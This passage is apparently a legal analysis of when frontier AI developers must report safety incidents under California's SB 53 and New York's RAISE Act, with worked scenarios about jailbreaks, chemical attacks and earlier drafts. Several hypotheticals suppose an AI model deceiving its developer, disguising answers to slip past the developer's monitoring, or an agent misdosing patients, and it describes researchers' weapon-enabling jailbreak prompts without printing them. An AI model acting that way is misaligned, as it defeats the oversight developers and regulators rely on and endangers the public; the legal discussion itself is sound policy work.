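This reading has some credible support. In many California lawsuits, the time limit for suing starts at discovery, and a plaintiff who has reason to suspect a wrong can't delay the start by declining to investigate. Cal OES says on its reporting page that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, which presumably includes reading warnings. There is also a policy argument, because a developer that has to answer for what it should have found has more reason to look. *Improving Frontier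 AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that current rules have important gaps in helping people to discover incidents. The public has learned of recent incidents only through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, government evaluators and the companies that rogue agents breached.

The text weighs against that reading, though. Some older reporting laws include a phrase like "should have known", but SB 53 does not. The comparison with lawsuits is also imperfect, because a plaintiff who is slow to investigate loses a claim, whereas a developer would owe the state a report on a date when nobody at the company knew there was anything to report. The same subsection also uses "discovers" for the separate 24-hour duty to warn authorities of imminent danger. A company can't warn anyone about a danger it hasn't noticed,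 so if the verb has one meaning throughout, that meaning is probably actual knowledge.

But if a manager tells staff to stop opening the researcher's messages for fear that she has found a victim, a court could well treat the company's deliberate ignorance as knowledge of what she had written.

Knowledge of the facts is therefore the best of the four readings. A court may disagree, so the prudent course for a developer is to plan around the earliest day it had good reason to think its model was involved in serious harm.

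### What lawyers advise about "discover"

In a Mondaq article for in-house counsel, first published by *Today's General Counsel* in January 2026, lawyers recommend that companies define the key undefined terms that trigger deadlines, such as "discover," but they do not suggest a definition. They also recommend an internal protocol for identifying and reporting incidents within 15 days.

An internal definition of discovery is useful because the person reading the inbox on a Sunday needs to know when to phone someone, and a company that has applied one written rule to every claim will look better than one that chose a date after the event. But the definition doesn't bind the Attorney General or a court, so a rule that discovery occurs when the general counsel signs the incident memo would be convenient but quite risky. The same article sensibly recommends that the general counsel review every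 incident report, but if discovery means knowledge of the facts, that review must be finished within the 15 days.

### New York's two triggers

New York's law leaves less to interpretation than California's. Section 1422, as the New York State Senate publishes it, requires a developer to report within 72 hours of either a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred or learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has.

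The RAISE Act's determination trigger resembles California's confirmed-conclusion reading, but the statute does not specify who makes the determination. Read literally, it could let a police finding start the 72 hours even if the developer had never heard of it. The drafters can't have wanted that, and the state doesn't seem to read it that way. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), a news report that draws on the DFS office's web page, the 72 hours start when the company makes the determination.

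Under the reasonable-belief trigger, the developer must actually learn the facts, so an unopened email doesn't start the 72 hours. The facts must also be sufficient for a reasonable belief, but nobody at the company has to form one. If an analyst reads a transcript, a matching account record and a police statement about the attack, the period starts even if the analyst sees nothing significant in them.

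The developer must also believe that a critical safety incident has occurred, so being certain that the researcher's prompt works is not enough. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* therefore advises companies to make sure their internal procedures can distinguish a technical bug from a critical safety incident in time to meet the 72-hour deadline.

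The reasonable-belief trigger is older than the final law. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes an earlier version under which the 72 hours ran from learning of a safety incident or from learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gave the deadline as 72 hours after determination and did not mention reasonable belief. The final text replaces learning of the incident with a determination but keeps reasonable belief beside it. If lawmakers had wanted the company's own determination to control the deadline, they could have dropped the lower standard.

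### When the two triggers fall on different days

A developer will usually have a reasonable belief before it makes a determination. Because the statute joins the two triggers with "or", a developer could argue that it complies by meeting either deadline. Under that reading, a company with overwhelming evidence could wait six months, make its determination and report three days later. The reasonable-belief trigger would apply only to companies that never made a determination, and even they could avoid it by making one.

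The better reading is that each event creates its own duty to report within 72 hours, so the earlier one governs. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide, is consistent with this reading. It advises a company to ask during its investigation whether it has a reasonable belief, and not to assume that it can wait for final confirmation. It also recommends that staff record when the relevant facts became known, who assessed the event and when the company made its reporting decisions. Because New York's deadline is in hours and section 1422 has no exception for weekends, those records need a time of day as well as a date.

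The determination trigger still matters because a cautious chief executive may decide on thin evidence that an incident has occurred. The company then has 72 hours to report, even if the evidence would not have persuaded anyone else. A determination is also easier to prove, because a memo or meeting minutes will usually record it. If the company has already reported on the basis of a reasonable belief, a later determination shouldn't require a second report, though the company may amend its first one.

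The Department of Financial Services has a similar deadline in its cybersecurity rule, which gives regulated companies 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has occurred. Big I New York, an association of insurance agents, advises members in *Reporting Cybersecurity Incidents* that a vendor's notice of a breach could start the period. Mondaq's *Cyber Enforcement Hits Hard* reports that the department has imposed significant penalties for late notice.

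### When an outsider's evidence is enough on its own

The anonymous email claiming more than fifty deaths is not enough for a reasonable belief. Suppose the sender writes again, naming a town and a date, and the developer finds a newspaper report of an unexplained mass poisoning there on that day. The developer now has independent evidence of the harm, but only the sender's word that its model played a role. That is probably still not enough, although few people would defend a developer that stopped investigating at that point.

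Then the sender supplies a link to a shared conversation on the developer's own website, in which a user asks how to make the same poison two days before the attack and the model explains. An employee can open the link and see within a minute that the conversation is real. The developer now probably has facts sufficient for a reasonable belief, after only reading a newspaper and opening a link. A detective who sent the chat history from a suspect's laptop, with the account name and the laboratory results, would give the developer sufficient facts in a single message.

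The answer in these cases doesn't depend on whether engineers can reproduce the jailbreak. They might fail because the developer changed the model last week, but the attacker's conversation would still have happened. The sender's reputation doesn't settle much either. A well-known academic may be credible about the jailbreak without knowing whether anyone has used it, while a chat group member writing under a false name may know exactly who did.

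Where the suspected incident is a model deceiving its developer, outside evidence will rarely be enough without the developer's own logs.

A developer may also learn the facts from a regulator. The DFS office may pass a public report to other authorities, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. An investigator could then call a developer that has never heard from the original source and describe the evidence, and the developer would learn the facts from that call.

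### One report and six possible deadlines

Suppose both laws are in force and the attack with 60 victims took place in January 2027. Nobody has publicly connected it with an AI model. Some weeks later, on day 0, the researcher emails the developer a prompt she found in a private chat group and says members seem to be using it to get help with chemical weapons. She doesn't mention the attack. On day 2, the staff who sort such messages find her credible.

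A diligent firm would have searched its logs by day 4 and found the attacker's conversations. This developer tests the prompt first, and searches its logs only after its engineers get the prompt to work on day 6. On day 12 an analyst finds conversations that match the attack, and on day 13 the company's lawyers conclude that it must report.

| Law and reading | What starts the period | Start | Report due |
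|---|---|---|---|
| California, receipt | The email arrives | Day 0 | Day 15 |
| California, constructive knowledge | A diligent search would have found the conversations | Day 4 | Day 19 |
| California, knowledge of the facts | The logs link the bypass to the attack | Day 12 | Day 27 |
| California, confirmed conclusion | Counsel conclude that the incident is reportable | Day 13 | Day 28 |
| New York, reasonable belief | The logs link the bypass to the attack | Day 12 | Day 15 |
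| New York, determination | Counsel conclude that the incident is reportable | Day 13 | Day 16 |

If the earlier trigger applies, the New York report is due on day 15. A developer that sends Cal OES a report the same day meets California's deadline under all four readings of the California law. So from January 2027, a developer covered by both laws can often avoid the dispute about "discovering" by reporting to California whenever it reports to New York.

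That stops working when the investigation is slow. If the analyst had found the conversations on day 20, the New York report would have been due on day 23. The developer would already have missed California's deadline if it ran from receipt or constructive knowledge, but would have had until day 35 if it ran from knowledge of the facts. The table has only one day between knowledge and conclusion because the lawyers were quick. If they had taken a month, a California deadline that ran from their conclusion would have been a month later, which is the strongest practical objection to starting the period there.

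In the table, neither the triage decision on day 2 nor the reproduction on day 6 starts a period. An enforcer might argue that New York's 72-hour period should start on day 6. By then the developer knew that the prompt worked and had a credible statement that people were using it for chemical weapons, and its staff had presumably read about the attack in the news. The argument is not frivolous, but nothing yet tied this attack to this model, and attackers have made chemical weapons without help from AI. If the researcher's report had included a group member's boast about the attack along with his conversation with the model, the developer could have had a reasonable belief on day 2, and New York's deadline would have been day 5.

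New York can penalize a large developer for reporting an incident late, because the penalty applies to any failure to report as section 1422 requires, and the section sets a deadline. According to IRMI, the penalty depends on severity, with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* describes a pending bill, known as RAISE Act 2.0, that would apply the same maximums per day. Under the bill, a developer that waited until day 28 to tell New York would be 13 days late and could owe up to $13 million for a first violation.

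### Guidance from the two agencies

Cal OES has not said when the 15 days begin. According to the Mondaq article for in-house counsel, it had no official reporting system in January 2026 and was giving out interim contact details. Its reporting page now links to a portal but does not mention the 15 days.

The state's annual review of SB 53's definitions is not aimed at this problem either. The input form on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists three terms for comment: frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. Someone could raise the meaning of "discovering" in the space for optional input.

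California's trigger could change without an amendment if the federal government adopted its own reporting standard. Cal OES may designate a federal standard that is substantially equivalent to SB 53's or stricter. A developer that declared that it intended to follow the designated standard would then comply with SB 53 by meeting the federal terms, presumably including the federal rule for when the reporting period starts. New York allows the same choice, but the developer would have to send the DFS office a copy of each federal report when filing it.

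New York has published a little more. The DFS Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust opened its own portal on November 10, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) cites a department page titled "Information for Frontier Developers" and notes that the portal is behind a login, so an outsider can't easily check whether the incident form includes a question about when the developer first learned the facts. Infobae's account of the official page repeats the two statutory triggers but gives no examples of what makes a belief reasonable. It adds that a 24-hour warning to the police does not replace the 72-hour report to the state.

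According to the National Law Review guide, the department's current guidance makes summaries of internal risk assessments due within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter, but the department does not appear to have proposed a regulation on the incident triggers. This is perhaps because the office is new; WRFA reports that Governor Hochul announced its first full-time hire only in September. The office could adopt such a regulation under its general rulemaking power. It would not have the final say on penalties for failing to report, because the state's Attorney General brings those cases. She announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17.

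### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois will have its own law, SB 315, from the start of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes SB 315's requirements as similar to California's, with the addition of independent safety compliance audits, and Infobae also likens it to the California and New York laws. Neither outlet reports how long a developer has to report an incident in Illinois or what starts the period. A developer should check both in the text of SB 315 and not assume that Illinois copied either law, because a small difference in wording could move the start by more than a week. In the worked example, the period would start on day 13 if it ran from a determination, on day 12 if it ran from a reasonable belief, and on day 4 if it ran from when the developer should have known.

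## The 24-hour rule for imminent risk of death or serious injury

Both states require faster reporting than the usual 72 hours or 15 days when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In California, a developer has 24 hours from discovering that such an incident "poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury". Within that time it must disclose the incident to "an authority, including any law enforcement agency or public safety agency with jurisdiction". The authority must be "appropriate based on the nature of that incident and as required by law". Counsel Stack reproduces this rule as section 22757.13(c)(2) of the Business and Professions Code. New York's rule in section 1422, which the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) sets out, is the same except that it writes "24" in words.

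The 24-hour rule applies only if there is a critical safety incident and it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. For the second condition, danger to one person is enough, because the threshold of more than 50 casualties is part of the definition of catastrophic risk. Danger to property alone is not enough, so if a model carried out a cyberattack on its own and destroyed $2 billion of property without endangering anyone, the developer would have to file only the ordinary reports. Neither law defines "imminent".

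The first finding rules out most jailbreak reports. The researcher's biological-weapon prompt works and is dangerous, but it has harmed nobody, so it is probably not a critical safety incident. In that case, the 24 hours don't start, even if the engineers expect someone to misuse the prompt tomorrow.

A leak of weights that has injured nobody isn't a critical safety incident, however urgent it is, and the 24-hour disclosure doesn't have to go to the state. Short summaries of the rule tend to leave out these limits. eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*, written while SB 53 was still a bill, gave loss of control and weight leaks as examples of incidents that developers must report to the state within 15 days, "or 24 hours in urgent cases". A reader could easily conclude that developers must report any dangerous flaw to the state within a day.

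### An attack that has not happened yet

Suppose the researcher writes again on a Thursday. She has been reading a private chat group where one member is using her prompt to make a chemical weapon and says he will release it at a railway station on Saturday. She includes a link to his conversation with the model. Within an hour, the developer's staff find his account and see that she is right.

The danger is clearly imminent, but nobody has been harmed and the model has not deceived its developer. On a literal reading, there is no critical safety incident, so the 24-hour, 15-day and 72-hour deadlines do not start. The two reporting sections would therefore not require the developer to tell the police anything before the attack.

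It seems perverse for a rule about imminent danger to apply only after some harm has been done. Lawmakers presumably wanted the police to hear early enough to save lives, and courts must construe SB 53 liberally in line with its purposes. The main reply is that the rule would still be useful on the literal reading, because an attacker who has already hurt people may hurt more. If the man had released half of his chemical and kept the rest, the police would urgently need to know.

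The plot does not become a "critical safety incident" just because the police might call it an incident after finding a half-made weapon in a garage. The term has its own definition, which the ordinary meaning of "incident" can't replace. The word "poses" also implies that the incident already exists.

SB 53 protects employees who report that a catastrophic risk has created a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", whether or not an incident has occurred. The California Legislature could have used those words in the 24-hour rule but did not. In its analysis for the final floor vote, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the state's reporting channel as being for incidents "that have materialized".

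The state would have the best chance of applying the 24-hour rule if it could show that some harm had already occurred. If the man tested his chemical and made a neighbour ill, the illness would count as an incident under the looser reading of "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", and the 24-hour deadline would start. Under the stricter reading, the developer would have no duty to report until the attack had caused more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The choice between the readings matters more here than it does for the ordinary report, because the police could still prevent most of the harm.

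The literal reading is probably correct, and it leaves a serious gap in both laws. A developer in this position should call the police at once, and neither reporting section prevents it from doing so.

### Which incidents can look forward

All four kinds of incident can pose a danger that still lies ahead, but three of them need some harm first.

| Kind of incident | What must already have happened | A danger that could start the 24 hours |
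|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | A death or bodily injury | The thief still has the weights and is planning another attack |
| Catastrophic risk | Harm, though the amount is disputed | The attacker has more of the toxin |
| Loss of control | A death or bodily injury | The agent that gave one patient the wrong dose still runs other patients' pumps |
| Deception of the developer | The deception, with materially increased catastrophic risk | The model has secretly helped someone who is about to use a weapon |

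Only the deception category can apply before any harm to people or property has occurred. If the transcript in the railway station case shows that the model disguised its answers to get past the developer's monitoring, without being told to, there is a good argument that a critical safety incident has occurred, and the developer would have 24 hours to disclose it. The developer would have no deadline if the model had answered openly, even though the passengers would be in the same danger.

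Because a minor injury is enough for the loss-of-control category, a developer that gets an outside report of a malfunctioning agent should quickly check whether the agent has hurt anyone.

### When an unverified claim starts the 24 hours

Both states count the 24 hours from when the developer "discovers" the danger. New York's 24-hour rule omits the reasonable-belief wording found in its 72-hour rule. If "discovers" means knowing the facts, which seems the best reading for California's 15-day deadline, an outsider's unverified claim doesn't start the 24 hours in either state.

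However, while the developer must know that an incident has occurred, it only has to discover a risk of death or serious injury, not establish that either will happen. Once its staff know that the man has released some of his chemical and kept the rest, they can't delay the report until they find out whether he really means to use it.

New York's wording could make the emergency warning due after the report to the DFS office. Suppose that at noon on Monday a developer has enough evidence for a reasonable belief that an attack has occurred and that more victims will follow, but it doesn't confirm the facts until 6 p.m. on Wednesday. Its report to the DFS office is due by noon on Thursday. If discovery requires more than a reasonable belief, its warning to the police isn't due until 6 p.m. that day. The state could fairly argue that lawmakers can't have intended the emergency warning to come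 later, and that "discovers" should cover a well-founded belief. But lawmakers used different words in neighbouring paragraphs, and courts usually assume that such a difference is deliberate.

The developer has little time to investigate. Before SB 53 passed, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained that even the 15-day period left no flexibility for investigation and that a company might not know all the facts by then. Their objection would be stronger against a 24-hour period, except that the 24-hour rule prescribes no form or content for the disclosure, so a phone call telling the police what the developer knows would seem to be enough. Looking at the suspect's account is also more useful than reproducing the jailbreak, since the account shows what he has done.

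Neither reporting section protects a developer from liability for a mistaken warning. A company that reports an innocent user to the police may therefore face a complaint from that user, which gives its lawyers a reason to prefer waiting for confirmation.

### Whom the developer must tell

Law firms have described the recipient of the 24-hour notice differently. Davis Polk's *California governor signs Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) and a summary from Goodwin say the notice goes to Cal OES. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), like the statute, refers to an appropriate authority, which may be a police or public safety agency.

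Cal OES might count as a public safety agency, but it isn't a safe choice in an emergency because its web portal page for incident reports doesn't mention a 24-hour channel. If someone plans to attack a station on Saturday, the police are the obvious choice. For the faulty infusion pumps, a health regulator may be more appropriate. The rule requires disclosure to only one authority, but a developer can tell several.

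Both laws exempt incident reports submitted to Cal OES or the DFS office from public records rules, but those exemptions don't cover a disclosure to the police. Other rules may keep a police file confidential.

The words "as required by law" are ambiguous. The more plausible reading is that the developer must follow any other law that governs which agency to contact or how. For example, a hospital regulator may have its own reporting procedure, and privacy law may limit which user records the company can hand over. The words could also mean that the developer has to tell the police only when some other law already requires it, but then the rule would add almost nothing.

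The laws also don't say what to do when the victim is in another state or country. Neither rule is limited to authorities in California or New York. Police where the attack is likely to happen should have jurisdiction, and police where the suspect lives may have it too, but the developer may know neither place. A national agency is a sensible choice when the locations are unclear. According to bzh.life's *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, a Ukrainian report that relays the German newspaper Bild, OpenAI told the FBI about a man who had described to ChatGPT a plan to kidnap and kill his former girlfriend in Florida, and the FBI alerted investigators in Palm Beach.

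When the danger is abroad, contacting the police there directly may be faster. In a February letter, OpenAI promised the Canadian government to set up direct contacts with Canadian police (O'Leary, 2026). The words "with jurisdiction" don't exclude a foreign police force, although a cautious developer would probably tell an American agency as well.

### Whether the ordinary report is still due

California's 15-day rule begins "Subject to paragraph (2)", which is the 24-hour rule. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection read the 24-hour rule as replacing the 15-day rule when it applies, so a developer reports within 15 days "unless" the threat is imminent, in which case it reports to law enforcement within 24 hours. LexBlog similarly describes the reporting window as shortened to 24 hours.

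The developer probably has to make both the 24-hour disclosure and the report to Cal OES. The two rules don't conflict, because a developer can call the police on the first day and send Cal OES a report on the tenth. If the call replaced the report, Cal OES might never hear of the most dangerous incidents and would have to leave them out of its annual summary. New York's DFS office reads its own rule this way, according to Infobae's account of its web page.

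The 24-hour warning will usually come before the report to Cal OES, but not always. A developer might report an attack to Cal OES on day 10 and learn on day 12 that the attacker has more of the chemical. The 24 hours would start on day 12, and updating the Cal OES report would not be enough, because the developer would still need to tell the police.

The penalty for missing the 24-hour deadline could be clearer. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the AI evaluation organisation METR, quotes the clause that penalizes a large developer for failing to "report an incident as required by" section 22757.13. The 24-hour rule uses "disclose" instead of "report", so a developer could argue that the penalty covers only the ordinary report. That argument seems weak, since disclosing an incident is a way of reporting it and the rule is in the same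 section.

### What developers promise about calling the police

The statutory rule leaves out planned attacks, so whether anyone is warned of one depends largely on the developer's own policy. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* described a small team that reviews conversations in which users plan to harm others. If the reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm, OpenAI "may refer it to law enforcement". It did not refer cases of self-harm, to protect users' privacy. By April 2026, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* stated more firmly that the company notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

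A mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people and injured 27 in February 2026, between the two statements. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) recounts that about a dozen OpenAI staff had reviewed the suspect's posts about gun violence in June 2025. The company banned the account but did not tell the police, because it saw no credible, imminent threat. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account under its current criteria, which allow referral even if a user never mentions the target, means or timing of an attack.

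The 24-hour rule would not have helped even if it had been in force and the danger had been obvious, because the shooting itself would probably not have counted as a critical safety incident. A person carried out the attack with guns, and there were fewer than 50 casualties.

Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that OpenAI had typically referred about 15 to 30 cases a year. Its investigators wanted to refer far more, while its lawyers argued for users' privacy. OpenAI also worried that an unannounced police visit could distress a young person and their family. Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than six years' worth at the old rate. The looser criteria probably explain much of the increase.

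Anthropic has also reported users to the police. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a user who claimed on a Friday afternoon in August to have bought a rifle and named the company's chief executive as his target. Anthropic notified San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. The man later said he had been joking. Anthropic also reported a Florida woman who had told its chatbot that she would attack a sheriff's office. She faces a second-degree felony charge, according to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026). Brinsa objects that Anthropic's policies allow such referrals without stating who decides, how quickly or against what threshold. Anthropic had no statutory deadline in the rifle case because no critical safety incident had occurred, but the gap from Friday to Tuesday would be too long under a 24-hour rule that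 ran from the message.

SB 53 can make such promises binding, because a large developer must comply with its own published safety framework, which has to describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. Anthropic says its framework covers how it responds to safety incidents. If a developer promised in its framework to warn the police within 24 hours of confirming a planned chemical attack, it would have to keep that promise even though the statutory 24 hours had not begun.

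## What earlier drafts said about failed safeguards

A working jailbreak that has hurt nobody is probably not a critical safety incident under either state's law. Two earlier bills would have required developers to report some failures of that kind, when a "critical failure" of their controls came with a greater risk of mass harm. These were California's SB 1047, which the Legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Newsom vetoed the following month, and the RAISE Act as New York's lawmakers first passed it in June 2025.

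The table compares those two bills with the texts that followed. The SB 1047 wording comes from LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024), and the 2025 RAISE Act wording comes from AGORA's archived copy of the bill, *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). The SB 53 rows follow two analyses by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, from July and September 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine quoted the memorandum that Governor Hochul issued when she signed the RAISE Act. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* is the amendment she signed in March 2026.

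| Text | What developers had to report | What started the period | Period | Who received the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | An incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm", including through a critical failure of controls | Learning of the incident, or "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" in one | 72 hours | Attorney General |
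| RAISE Act, passed June 2025 | Known critical harm, or an incident giving "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", including a critical failure of controls | Same as SB 1047 | 72 hours | Attorney General, and Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services |
| SB 53, July 2025 | Any unauthorized access to weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; harmful loss of control; deception of the developer | "Discovering" the incident | 15 days | Attorney General |
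| SB 53, September 2025 | The same four kinds, most of them narrower | "Discovering" the incident | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Cal OES; a suitable authority if danger is imminent |
| Governor's memorandum, December 2025 | "Critical safety incidents" | Having "made or reached the determination" | 72 hours | A new state office |
| New York amendment, March 2026 | The same four kinds as SB 53 in September 2025 | A "determination", or facts sufficient for "a reasonable belief" | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | DFS office; a suitable authority if danger is imminent |

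### The clause on failed controls

The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act required developers to report "safety incidents", which included any known case of "critical harm". Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

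Developers also had to report some events before any such harm occurred, if an event gave demonstrable evidence that the risk of it had increased. There were four kinds:

- a model acting autonomously, other than at a user's request
- theft, malicious use, accidental release or escape of a model's weights
- "the critical failure of any technical or administrative controls"
- unauthorized use of a model

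SB 1047 had almost the same list a year earlier, and New York adopted its 72-hour rule nearly word for word. New York's drafters presumably worked from the California bill, but they made two changes that matter for jailbreaks. SB 1047 covered unauthorized use only when someone used the model "to cause or materially enable critical harm", and New York dropped that condition. New York also required only that an incident be evidence of increased risk, whereas under SB 1047 the incident itself had to increase the risk.

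### Whether a verified jailbreak would have qualified

If New York's June 2025 text had been in force when the researcher submitted her biological-weapon prompt on Monday morning and the engineers reproduced the result that afternoon, the safeguard that should have blocked the answer would have counted as a technical control that failed. Lawmakers did not define "critical". Letting through a vague answer once in fifty attempts would hardly be a critical failure, but reliably letting through expert help on the subject the safeguard exists to block seems to be one.

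Unauthorized use is another possibility, because people who jailbreak a model usually break the developer's terms. It would fit a stranger better than the researcher, who was in a programme that invited her to try jailbreaking the model.

The developer would then have had to decide whether the transcript was evidence of an increased risk of mass casualties. The natural baseline is what the developer previously believed the risk to be, as with the deception category in the current laws. If the developer had released the model assuming its biological safeguards worked, a reliable way around them would be evidence that the risk was higher than it thought. The evidence would be much weaker if the model had only repeated a textbook. The June text did not exclude public information, but it required that the developer's use, storage or release of the model "caused or materially enabled" the harm.

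A developer's best objection would have concerned the human attacker. Under the definition of critical harm, harm inflicted by another person counted only if all of these were true:

- the developer's activities were a substantial factor
- the attacker's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of them
- the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm through different design, security measures or safety protocols

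A biological attack is a possible consequence of releasing a chatbot, but few people would call it probable. If the definition had covered only probable consequences, weapons misuse would almost never have counted, even though lawmakers had listed weapons first. A court would probably have found a way to avoid that result.

A serious, reproducible jailbreak of this kind would probably have been reportable, and the developer would have had to report it to New York by Thursday afternoon.

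The June 2025 text would also have given outside reports much more weight. A developer that reproduced the prompt would have known that a control had failed, so an afternoon's work could have started the 72-hour deadline. In the earlier example of the attack with 60 victims, the engineers reproduced the prompt on day 6 and an analyst connected it to the attack on day 12. The June text would have required a report by day 9, before anyone at the company knew of the connection.

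Because facts sufficient for a reasonable belief were enough, a detailed submission from a credible researcher, with the exact prompt and a full transcript, could have started the 72 hours even before anybody tested it. An unverified screenshot probably could not have.

SB 1047 would have been harder to apply to the same facts. The researcher's private message doesn't increase the risk of an attack, and if anything it lets the developer fix the weakness. The developer could say that the weakness had existed since the model's release and that somebody only found it on Monday. The counterargument is that a safeguard that doesn't work leaves the public at greater risk than one that does, no matter who finds out. Both arguments are reasonable. The developer's argument would have been much weaker if someone had posted the prompt on a public forum, because many more people could then have used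 it.

SB 1047 also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, an early form of the public-information exclusion in the current laws.

### How SB 53 narrowed

Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. By July 8, 2025, SB 53 had its own list of critical safety incidents, with no clause on failed controls. That list was still broader than the enacted one. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it covered unauthorized access to a model's weights even if nobody was hurt, loss of control that caused only property damage, and a model's deception of its developer even without evidence of increased catastrophic risk.

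An ordinary jailbreak would not have met the July definition either, but two unusual kinds would have come closer than they do now. If a customer used a developer's fine-tuning service to remove a model's refusals, in breach of the terms, the developer would arguably have had to report an unauthorized modification of the weights even if no one had been injured. And if a model disguised its answers to get past the developer's monitoring, the developer could not have argued that it already knew the model did this and that the risk had not materially increased.

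At the July committee stage, Wiener agreed to add a fifth kind of incident that required no harm. A developer would have had to report the first time a model reached a threshold for dangerous capability or catastrophic risk in the developer's own safety protocol. Because the clause was about what a model could do, a failed safeguard would have mattered only as evidence of that. An outsider's jailbreak could have provided such evidence if the transcript showed that the model could give expert-level weapons help that the company's tests had missed. But a developer usually adds strong biological safeguards because it already thinks the model might be dangerous. In that case it might well have reported the threshold months earlier, and a later bypass would not have required another report under this clause.

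The 24-hour rule came from the same set of amendments. The committee compared SB 53's 15-day deadline with the RAISE Act's 72-hour deadline and asked whether prompt reporting was necessary and whether the Attorney General was the right person to respond to an imminent threat. Wiener kept the 15-day deadline and added a separate, faster warning to law enforcement.

The committee gave "the detection that their model helped develop a bioweapon" as its example of an incident that would call for this warning. The example supports the argument that the rule should cover the planned railway station attack, because someone can develop a weapon long before using it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection repeated the example in September, after the amendments that narrowed the definition. It is probably the best evidence in SB 53's history for a wider reading of the emergency rule,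 but it is one phrase in a staff analysis, and the statutory definition weighs against that reading.

In the same September analysis, the committee said that a developer would still have 15 days to report to Cal OES after alerting law enforcement, so the "unless" in its opening summary was probably shorthand.

The September amendments removed the capability-threshold clause and gave the weights, loss-of-control and deception categories their enacted limits. The committee's list of concessions to the bill's opponents includes the new harm requirements but doesn't separately list the removal of the threshold clause.

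### How New York ended up with two triggers

Hochul's first offer to New York's lawmakers was almost a copy of SB 53. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but New York lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), it gave companies 15 days to report an incident and required a report only when one had definitely taken place. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) adds that she had reportedly threatened to veto the bill if she could not replace its text with California's. Legislators accepted most of the California text but won back the 72-hour deadline and the reasonable-belief language.

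On December 19, 2025, Governor Hochul and the bill's sponsors gave different accounts of when developers must report. Hochul wrote in her signing memorandum that the 72 hours would run from when a developer had "made or reached the determination" that there had been a critical safety incident, and did not mention reasonable belief. Senator Andrew Gounardes's office announced in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), a press release for the sponsors, that developers must report "any time they reasonably believe a safety incident has occurred". The amendment that became law in March 2026 has both triggers, joined by "or".

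This history explains why the triggers overlap awkwardly. "Determination" seems to have come from the governor's side, and "reasonable belief" from the June bill and, before that, SB 1047. The history also supports the view that the earlier trigger starts the deadline. Legislators had bargained for a duty that would begin before a company was certain, and they would have gained very little if a company with a reasonable belief could wait until it had made a determination.

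A court would give the press release limited weight because it is one side's account of a deal, written before the amendment existed. The governor's memorandum is the other side's account. The release also uses "safety incident", the June term, which included failed controls, so a reader could think that a reasonable belief in a serious jailbreak is enough to require a report. The amendment uses "critical safety incident", with California's narrower meaning.

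Hochul's memorandum also provided that a developer reporting an incident with a model modified by an unaffiliated company "may describe limitations on the frontier developer's knowledge". In *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, Berman and Oberfield (2025) saw this as an attempt to soften the developer's liability. The provision would have helped a developer that heard from an outsider about a jailbreak in another company's fine-tuned version of its model and could not see that company's logs. The amended section 1422 does not include it, but a developer in that position can presumably still explain in its short description what it doesn't know.

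### Whether lawmakers meant to leave out harmless failures

In California, the best evidence that the omission was deliberate is that Wiener wrote both SB 1047, which had the failed-controls clause, and SB 53, which doesn't, so he presumably knew what he was leaving out. He may have dropped the clause to get a bill signed, although the parts of Newsom's veto message that the Assembly committee quoted don't mention incident reporting. In those parts, Newsom mainly objects that SB 1047 covered only the most expensive models and didn't consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

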